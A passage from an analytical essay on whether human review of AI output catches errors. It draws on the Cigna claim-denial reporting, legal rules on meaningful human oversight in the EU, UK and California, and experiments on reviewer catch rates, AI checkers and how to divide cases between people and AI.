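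Cigna's doctors were supposed to provide the medical judgment that many states require before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds, but former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former doctor there told ProPublica. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

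One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds per claim. Spending five minutes on each would have taken five years of full-time work, so no doctor could have read the files and kept up. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured by Cigna, challenged the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the decision. An outside doctor then read the medical record, which showed that the test had confirmed a deficiency, and found the test medically necessary. Few patients reached an outside review, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

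Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It wrote that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients had already received the care before the review. The documents don't show how many denials were wrong, and a decision made in 1.2 seconds can still be correct. According to HealthLeaders, the report led to a congressional committee investigation, and patients sued over the system.

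Cigna also had a different incentive from the other organizations. Unlike a fake citation, which embarrasses a law firm, an unjustified denial saves an insurer money unless the patient appeals. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, its staff estimated that this would add 17,800 denials and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per denial. Paying a doctor to read each file would have used up much of that saving.

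### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who was supposed to check | What they could consult | Time for the check | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | The project team | Its own source list | Not published | An academic and a journalist |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | The firm's lawyers and its citation review | Public court decisions | Not published, but the motion was urgent | Opposing lawyers |
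| Medical papers | Authors, peer reviewers and editors | Online databases | Not published | Other researchers, using software |
| Cigna | Company doctors | No patient records, according to former employees | 1.2 seconds on average | An outside doctor, in one patient's case |

In all four cases, somebody outside the organization found the errors. This is partly a selection effect, because newspapers would not have reported a mistake that Deloitte's own staff had caught in June. But the outsiders also had advantages. Rudge knew the scholars whose work the report cited, Boies Schiller had a case to win, and van Terheyden's outside reviewer had the medical record.

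Only Cigna's doctors lacked the source material. In the other three cases, reviewers could have looked up each reference, and checking whether a book exists is far easier than judging a legal argument or a diagnosis. Access to the evidence is therefore not enough if nobody has time to check it, or if each person assumes that someone else has checked it. That assumption is tempting when several people work on a document, as they did on all of these filings and papers.

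Speed was clearly a priority at Cigna, where the scorecards counted cases. ProPublica doesn't describe a formal quota, and nobody has reported such targets in the other three cases, where the pressure more likely came from deadlines and other work.

None of the published accounts mentions a record of which sources reviewers opened. Sullivan & Cromwell tracked who completed its AI training, and Cigna tracked how many claims each doctor denied. Neither record shows whether anyone checked a particular citation or claim. Without a record of what reviewers checked, a firm has to reconstruct its review from memory after something goes wrong. This may be why Deloitte described the same review in two ways.

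### Why acceptance and edit rates don't measure checking

A firm could use its own software to measure how often employees accept AI output unchanged or how heavily they edit it. These figures are easy to collect, but they don't show whether anyone checked the work.

Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 AI-written briefs, change 50 of them and accept the rest. All three have an acceptance rate of 95%.

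| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50 | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong briefs corrected | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Right briefs spoiled | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong after review | 0 | 150 | 60 |

Reviewer A caught everything, Reviewer B missed three-quarters of the errors, and Reviewer C made the work worse. The acceptance rate depends on the AI's error rate, the reviewer's catch rate and the overcorrection rate, so a firm can't work out those three rates from the acceptance rate alone.

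Edit rates also don't distinguish a careful cyborg from a self-automator, as Candelon and colleagues pointed out. A cyborg might spend 40 minutes comparing the AI's analysis with the interview notes and have it correct two mistakes. But the corrections happen in the chat, before there is a final document to edit, so the cyborg's edit rate is zero, the same as that of a self-automator who submits the first answer.

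Counting prompts would distinguish these two, but not a cyborg who used five prompts on the facts from one who used five on the tone. Edit rates can also overstate how much someone checked. Someone who changes "utilize" to "use" in every memo has an edit rate of 100% without having checked any figures, and the physicians in the patient-message simulation often edited a wrong draft without fixing its error. If a firm rewards editing, it will probably get more edits of this kind.

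Review time is slightly more useful, but only when it is extremely short. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, which is enough to show that they weren't reading patient files. A 30-minute average wouldn't prove that they were, because a doctor could do other work with the claim open on the screen. To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, a firm would have to plant errors, as researchers do, or have someone recheck a sample.

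### Errors that reviewers did catch

Human review sometimes works. Topaz began the audit of medical papers after an AI tool inserted a fake reference into one of the team's own manuscripts. Topaz had been using the tool to polish the text and didn't notice. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz says the reference got through several layers of peer review before an editor spotted it. The journal asked about it a few weeks after submission, according to Bove, and the fake reference was never published.

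In this case, a journal's review process caught an AI error that an AI researcher and the peer reviewers had missed. But this is one error, and we know about it only because Topaz chose to talk about it. Deloitte says its staff also corrected some of the AI's mistakes, but the letter doesn't include a number. We can't calculate a catch rate from either example.

Published failures can't provide one either. Suppose 50 filings with fake citations reach the courts. Lawyers might have drafted 100 such filings and caught half of them, or drafted 5,000 and caught 99%. The public would see only those 50 in both cases, because a lawyer who deletes a fake citation before filing has no reason to announce it.

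The audit of medical papers gives a better estimate of how common fake references are, because it covers all of the papers, including those without problems. More than 99% of recent papers had no fake reference that the software could detect. But the audit doesn't show how many manuscripts had one when they were submitted, so it can't separate the effect of good reviewing from that of careful authors.

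The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, according to Robert. The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, and courts often rule months after a filing. If the decline is real, lawyers may be checking more carefully, or the AI may be producing fewer fake citations. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. If that is right, the number of fake citations could keep falling even if lawyers check no more carefully.

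## What does the law count as meaningful human oversight?

The main rules in the EU, the UK and California require a human reviewer who understands the AI's output and has the authority to change the result. None of them sets a minimum time for each review or a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch. They apply mostly to important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. They wouldn't have covered Deloitte's invented citations, or most of what office workers do with AI.

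### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and its oversight rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices and machinery. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the other high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants, evaluating workers, grading students, scoring credit, pricing health insurance and deciding who gets public benefits.

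The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

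A provider can meet these requirements by making such oversight possible, even if the overseers then find no errors. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, requiring at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border control.

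The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). It's unusual for a law to name a psychological bias. A warning on the screen might be enough to comply, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, so making people aware of it probably won't reduce it much.

The company that uses the system, called the deployer, has to choose the overseers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't mention time. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time to do the job, but the article leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. Deployers must still follow the provider's instructions, so a provider could require more careful review than the Act does.

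Article 26 sets qualifications for the person who oversees the AI, so McClune (2026) overstates the problem in *AI's human in the loop means you* by complaining that "nobody says who exactly the person is". But Article 26 doesn't explain how to do the job.

These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, including recruitment, as National Law Review reports, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

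The guidance is unfinished too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and they cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply.

### When is a decision "solely automated"?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies can make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

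A company could easily avoid these limits if one click by an employee made a decision no longer "solely" automated. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European data protection authorities addressed this in 2017 by writing that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review".

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) that is usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it gave her the score but, citing trade secrecy, wouldn't explain how it had weighed the information behind it. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

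The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to applicants because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The court relied on a finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court didn't examine how carefully bank employees reviewed each application. A careful employee might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score, if the scores were good. So the ruling is a poor test of whether anyone checked, but it still protects applicants, because the score largely determines the result either way.

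In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million under Article 22 and a related rule on informing people. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, without adequate human review. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there was no human review from 2018 to 2022, and that Uber has appealed. If there was no review, the case is a warning to companies that skip it, but it doesn't settle how much review is enough.

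Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider reform, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft from the member states seemed to drop the change. The member states agreed on their position in October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing text applies until they finish.

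### The British and Californian tests

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, summarizes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. Companies can now make most such decisions if they inform the people affected and let them object, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

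The act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging a case must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes scoring people. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looks at whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Simply applying the software's result doesn't count.

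The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how the regulator examined employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most employers believed the tools only supported human decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO concluded that the employers were, in practice, using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring candidates, so the software had effectively rejected those people.

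The ICO published its draft guidance on the new rules in March. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

California's rules are more specific. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, a decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. The duties apply only when a business uses the technology for a significant decision, according to CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, in which the state's privacy regulator answers public comments.

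### One recruiter under four sets of rules

Suppose an employer buys an AI tool that ranks 300 applicants for a job. The recruiter has had training, can open every CV and can overrule any ranking. But the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications carefully and rejects the other 280 after glancing at each score for five seconds. Those rejections take about 23 minutes, whereas spending five minutes on each application would take about 23 hours.

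| Rules | Do the five-second rejections count as human decisions? | Result | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | It makes no difference to whether the tool is high-risk | The provider must make oversight possible, and the employer must assign a qualified overseer | December 2, 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because the review is a token one | Illegal unless an exception applies | Already in force |
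| UK | No, on the ICO's reading | Legal with safeguards, subject to limits on sensitive data | Already in force |
| California | No, because the recruiter didn't analyze the output and other relevant information | The employer has extra duties, such as notifying applicants | January 1, 2027 |

The British answer is the clearest, because the ICO gives a nearly identical example. A tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager was trained to review every score. Candidates whose applications the manager read properly did get a human decision. The same recruiter can therefore be meaningfully involved in the decisions on only 20 of 300 applicants.

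The GDPR could also apply to the company that supplies the ranking. If that company produces the ranking itself and the recruiter nearly always follows it, a court might treat the ranking as a decision, as in SCHUFA. But that case involved a credit agency with its own data on consumers, so it's uncertain how far the ruling extends to a company that only processes applications for an employer.

Under the AI Act, the speed of the review doesn't affect whether the tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, classes a candidate-ranking tool as high-risk even when recruiters can override it, because the rankings are a main input to the decision. This seems sensible, since a company could otherwise avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who does nothing. The five-second rejections might still break the Act's rules on deployers, for instance if the provider's instructions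 require someone to read each application.

Suppose the recruiter spends five minutes reading each of the 300 applications and agrees with every ranking. The employer would probably satisfy the British and Californian tests, and so avoid the extra duties, even if the recruiter missed every mistake in the ranking. These rules all test whether a reviewer is qualified or engaged, not whether the review catches errors. This matters because in most experiments people caught half or fewer of the AI's errors, including when they were qualified and paying attention.

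The Californian test may affect who reviews decisions. According to National Law Review, the work will probably fall to fairly senior people, because reviewers need explicit authority to change decisions. Senior people's time is expensive, so firms have a reason either to accept the extra duties or to rush the review in the hope that nobody checks.

### How much office work falls outside the rules

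A consultant who has an AI write a memo on which brand to invest in isn't making a decision about a person, and the task isn't on the AI Act's list. None of the four sets of rules would usually require anyone to review that memo. The same is true of most reports, emails, presentations and computer code, and of an agent's actions, such as deleting the wrong folder.

Some work close to the listed uses is not covered. The AI Act's list covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps a lawyer draft a motion, as at Sullivan & Cromwell. In recruitment, the Commission exempts tools that only schedule interviews or organize CVs in a database.

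Whether the high-risk rules apply to a chatbot can change from one task to the next. They don't apply when a manager uses it to polish a presentation, but asking it to pick the best five of 40 CVs is a listed use. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude such uses. An employer that puts an ordinary chatbot to a high-risk use could also take on some of the provider's obligations. Many managers who do this probably won't realize that special rules apply.

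This line is defensible because a rejected applicant has no control over the employer's software, while a consulting client can choose another firm. Contracts, professional rules and ordinary liability also cover some of the remaining work. But the line means that most of the "human in the loop" promises companies make about everyday AI use are voluntary.

### Green's argument that oversight rules can do harm

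In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make things worse. The policies assume that people can recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green reviewed evidence that people mostly can't do this reliably. Requiring human review therefore provides less protection than it appears to, yet it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. It also lets the agency and the software company blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

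Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency adopts the algorithm.

The evidence on catch rates supports the first part of the argument. It is harder to show that oversight rules lead anyone to adopt a bad system, since we can't observe what agencies would have done without the rules. The ICO's findings provide some support. Employers said that managers' involvement in recruitment meant their tools weren't making decisions, but for many candidates the managers did very little.

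Nearly half of the fraud accusations made with Michigan's MIDAS system were false, even after human review. In Green's view, the state should never have used a system that bad, and no reviewer could have made it acceptable.

One reply to Green's objection is that the law doesn't rely on reviewers alone. Article 14 of the AI Act aims human oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, which include rules on data quality and accuracy. A system as inaccurate as MIDAS shouldn't reach a reviewer if regulators enforce those requirements properly, though the objection applies in full if they don't.

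Courts and regulators can also look beyond the formal process to what happens in practice, as the CJEU did with banks' use of SCHUFA's scores and the ICO did with recruiters. That makes it harder for a company to pass off a nominal reviewer as meaningful oversight. But somebody has to investigate, and a penalty can come years later. The Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 for conduct that had ended in 2022.

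### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related danger for reviewers. She argues that the human in an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

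One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Operators thought this meant the valve was shut, and made the accident worse by cutting the flow of cooling water. The people who designed the panel had given the operators misleading information, though it's easy to call what happened operator error.

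A recruiter with an hour to process 300 applications could be in a similar position. If the software's ranking turns out to have discriminated against women, the company can point out that the recruiter approved every rejection and had the authority to overrule it.

The AI Act and the GDPR place their main duties on companies rather than on the employee who clicks "approve". In the Uber case, the company received the fine. Article 26 of the AI Act should also give reviewers some protection, because an employer that gives an overseer no training or support has broken its own obligation. But these laws don't stop a company from disciplining or firing a reviewer, and licensed professionals can be personally responsible for what they sign, as the two lawyers fined in Delaware were.

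Elish's term "moral crumple zone" applies to people whose responsibility exceeds their control, as it did for Cigna's doctors if they were approving denials without patient records. It doesn't apply to the lawyers, who could have looked up every case. It's reasonable to hold people responsible for a check they had the time and means to do. Removing the human wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since a company could then blame the software, leaving nobody to answer for the decision.

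### Reasons for human review besides catching errors

Much of the case for keeping a person involved comes from the need to correct mistakes after a decision. A rejected applicant might know that the software misread a foreign degree or counted a year of parental leave as unemployment. The right to contest a decision is useful only if someone will listen and has the power to change the result.

Handling such complaints is also easier than routine review. The reviewer sees fewer cases, a larger share of them are likely to contain errors, and the complaint usually indicates where to look. Nick van Terheyden's challenge to Cigna was one such complaint, and it succeeded.

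But contesting a decision helps only people who know they can and have the time. Many rejected job applicants never find out that software ranked them, although the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when those systems make or assist decisions about them. In a 2025 ruling described by Rijo, the CJEU held that companies must explain the procedure they actually applied and can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. Nobody complains about an error in their own favor, so appeals can't replace checks on the system as a whole.

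Accountability is another reason to require human review, because a regulator can enforce the requirement without proving that each decision was wrong. Uber broke the rule by letting software make serious decisions alone, so the Dutch authority could act even if some of the suspended drivers had committed fraud.

These replies don't refute Green, whose main objection is to treating a reviewer as proof that a system is safe to adopt. A person who hears appeals is valuable even if routine reviewers miss most errors. A law could require companies to show that a system works before they use it, and also let everyone affected by the system appeal to a person.

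## What makes human review catch more, and when is it worth the cost?

Choosing which outputs people review seems to help more than telling them how to review. In a large fact-checking experiment, results were best when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Asking reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's is a popular alternative, but it has had mixed results. When an AI is usually right, even a good reviewer can cost more than the errors they prevent.

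### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already worked out an answer has something to compare the AI's answer with. Researchers call this a form of "cognitive forcing" because it makes people think before they can accept advice. In a recent trial it didn't help against automation bias, although it seems like an obvious defense.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings,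 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, the physicians who judged first got 52% right, and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also catch rates. Guessing would have got 50% right.

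With 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap could be due to chance. The results are consistent with any effect of judging first from 27 points worse to about 2 points better. Judging first may therefore have done no harm, but a large benefit is very unlikely, at least in this setting.

The accuracy of the physicians' first answers stayed about the same throughout. Those who judged first did badly at the end because they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

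Real systems rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. In the last ten recordings, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the on-screen picture as an extra clue that something was broken, but this may have confused people instead of alerting them.

Cognitive forcing looked better in an earlier experiment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. When the AI was wrong, 8% of people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation chose the right ingredient to remove, compared with 27% of people whom the software made think first. People with no AI got 49% right on the same questions.

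The 27% combines three designs, in which people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The three didn't differ significantly, so the experiment isn't strong evidence for deciding first in particular. Across all questions, people who had to think first under any of the three designs scored 57%, and those who didn't scored 56%. They must therefore have not followed some of the AI's good advice, which roughly canceled out the errors they caught.

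*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of clinicians working on diagnoses, found little overall difference between having the AI give its opinion before the clinician and after. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% without it. The 3-point difference between the first two could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9 points higher than those who saw it second, a statistically significant difference.

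### Keeping the first answer

If people are abandoning good first answers, a firm could stop them from revising. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

The researchers simulated this procedure with over 41,000 judgments from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten, it beat the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The average gain was about 4.5 percentage points, and the procedure needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

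However, the procedure did about 12 points worse than the usual arrangement when the AI was wrong. People often made the same mistake as the AI, and if the first person did, nobody checked further. The overall gain came from the 77% of cases where the AI was right. In the usual arrangement, people took the AI's advice only 34% of the time when it correctly disagreed with them, whereas the second person in the new procedure sided with it 71% of the time. A firm that used this procedure would get more right answers overall but catch fewer of the AI's errors.

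The benefit also disappears as the AI improves. If people are right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the procedure gets about 83% right with an AI that is right 80% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the procedure gets only 89% right, because two people can outvote the AI when it is right. The procedure suits short decisions better than long documents, since the first person has to do the whole task.

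### Checking against outside evidence

Reviewers can also compare the AI's output with a filing, a database or a patient's record. There is little direct evidence about how much this helps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several earlier studies that measured whether people relied on wrong answers but not whether they tried to check them.

Brodeur and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing what makes human review catch more. Teams that could read the original data and code found more errors than teams that had to work through ChatGPT. *The verification divide*, an online training module, describes a 13-item questionnaire about checking habits. Among 1,341 people studied, those with higher scores were better at catching falsehoods in a fact-checking task. The module concludes that people can learn to check, but the correlation doesn't show this, because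 people who check more may already know more.

Requiring a check doesn't ensure that people look at the evidence. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built a system for writing literature reviews that stops at three points until the researcher approves its work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 35% of 63 participants rated their trust in its summaries without additional checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. The survey measured trust, so we don't know how many would have skipped the check. Participants also asked for clearer links between the text and its sources.

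Islam and colleagues conclude that designers should deliberately choose how much checking to require for each approval. For example, the software could make the reviewer enter the page of the filing where each figure appears. People accept more wrong answers when rejecting one takes extra effort, and with this design, accepting an answer would take effort too.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

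These remedies are useful only to a firm that can tell whether they worked. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes that executives plant known errors in the work their reviewers receive, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the AI must hand a case to a person. Neely doesn't report a trial of this proposal.

Planting errors is a much more efficient way to measure how many errors reviewers catch than waiting for real ones. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, an expert who rechecks 200 outputs will find about four errors, too few to estimate a catch rate. If the firm plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

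The firm also needs to include outputs it knows are right, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. This takes a larger sample, because even if reviewers spoil none of 100 right outputs, the true overcorrection rate could be as high as 3%, which is enough to make review of a good system harmful.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A firm that plants only mistyped digits will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch, since people find those far more easily than errors that require knowledge of the subject. Reviewers who know about the test may also pay more attention than usual, which would inflate the measured catch rate, though the extra attention could be a benefit in itself. Planted errors also let the firm tell reviewers what they missed, and in the puzzle experiments a combination of bonuses and feedback helped people reject wrong answers.

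Random audits estimate how many errors remain after review. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal for experts to audit random samples of a medical AI's work, which would reduce the reliance on overstretched clinicians. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice when a system is failing.

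This suggests that judging first is better used to detect when an AI gets worse. In the heart-sound trial, the physicians' own first answers stayed about as accurate while the AI got worse, so the two must have disagreed increasingly often. A hospital that recorded those first answers could have spotted the AI's decline from the rising number of disagreements, even though most of the physicians didn't notice it.

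### AI checkers that reject good work

A second AI can check far more output than a person can, and it doesn't get tired. Claude Code's automated check, for example, stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. But even a checker that catches every error can be bad if it also rejects good work.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as checkers on 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The recommendation either met them all or failed exactly one, and whenever it failed one, the checker could see a customer review that revealed the problem.

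The researchers varied what the assistant said about its own work. In some versions it said nothing, and in others it listed the requirements and said it had verified each one. The checkers caught between 99% and 100% of the errors whatever the assistant wrote.

The elaborate accounts made the checkers reject more correct recommendations instead. On average, the rate of wrong rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one. For Qwen3-Next, it rose from 58% to 96%. For two Claude models, it rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

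In the review formula's terms, the checkers' overcorrection rate rose while their catch rate stayed near 100%. Chen and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a checker can tell good work from bad (sensitivity) from how much doubt the checker needs before rejecting something (criterion). The longer accounts barely affected sensitivity, but the checkers needed less doubt before rejecting work. A longer account contains more claims, and some checkers treated a claim they couldn't confirm as a mistake.

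Part of the problem was easy to fix. The reviews didn't show which restaurant they were about, and the checkers gave this as their reason for about 60% of wrong rejections. When the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review, Qwen3-Next's wrong rejections after the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. The model's stated confidence didn't help identify wrong rejections, since it averaged 94 out of 100 when wrongly rejecting a recommendation and 95 when correctly accepting one.

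Chen and colleagues also calculate that, out of 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the extra suspicion from the elaborate accounts led checkers to catch 7 more errors but raise 105 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 2% of the recommendations were wrong, a missed error would have to do about 700 times as much harm.

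These errors were easy to find, so the experiment doesn't show how well AI checkers find hidden ones. *The verification divide* describes a July 2026 test in which models had to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. The best model found it 94% of the time in short records of the agent's work but 50% of the time in long ones.

### Which cases should people decide?

So far, the reviewer has checked every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ask which cases to automate, which to give to people, and whether to show those people the AI's prediction.

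Their method is for yes-or-no questions where the AI gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that a statement is true. The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance are true. If the AI decides alone on those statements, it will answer "true" and be right about 70% of the time. The researchers compare this with how often people are right when they know the AI's estimate. The decision should go to the AI or the people, depending on which is right more often.

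To measure this, they had 1,501 people in the United States each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw an estimate from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance to win $20. Three points on the resulting curve show the pattern:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person decides, knowing the estimate |
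|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. The best policy was therefore to let the AI judge any statement where its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and give people the rest.

The researchers then tested five policies on 2,000 new participants.

| Policy | Right |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |
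| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. People improved on that only when they decided some of the cases rather than all of them. Once the cases were divided between people and the AI, showing people the AI's estimate made almost no difference, because an estimate near 50% contains little information. If a law or a client requires a person to make every decision, showing the estimate raises the score by 3.4 points.

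People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%, but this did little to reduce accuracy. Accuracy suffered mainly because people put too much weight on what they had found or believed themselves. Correcting this would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

They also calculated that a computer combining people's answers with the AI's estimates would have got 75.3% right, barely more than the best policy. They take this as a sign that asking for people's views up front would add little. However, participants had already seen the AI's estimate when they gave those answers, so the calculation isn't a clean test of independent first judgments.

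With a better model, people need to review far fewer statements. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web access. Alone, it got 86.4% right. The best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people decided everything, accuracy would fall to 83%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

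The method is hard to apply to most office work because a memo doesn't come with one calibrated probability. It also treats every mistake as equally serious. Under the best policy, nobody checks a statement the AI is 99% sure about, although one in a hundred of those will be wrong. That is sensible for trivia from Wikipedia, but not for drug interactions, where a mistake could be fatal.

### A test of whether review pays

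The review formula from the first section can include money. Let *L* be the loss from each error and *c* the cost of reviewing one output, with *e*, *d* and *f* as before. Review pays if:

*L*[*e·d* − (1 − *e*)*f*] > *c*

The term in brackets is the share of outputs the reviewer fixes minus the share they make wrong. Suppose each error costs $500, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors and introduces errors into 1% of correct outputs.

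| Per 1,000 outputs | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 60 | 12 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 9 | 9.8 |
| Net reduction in errors | 51 | 2.2 |
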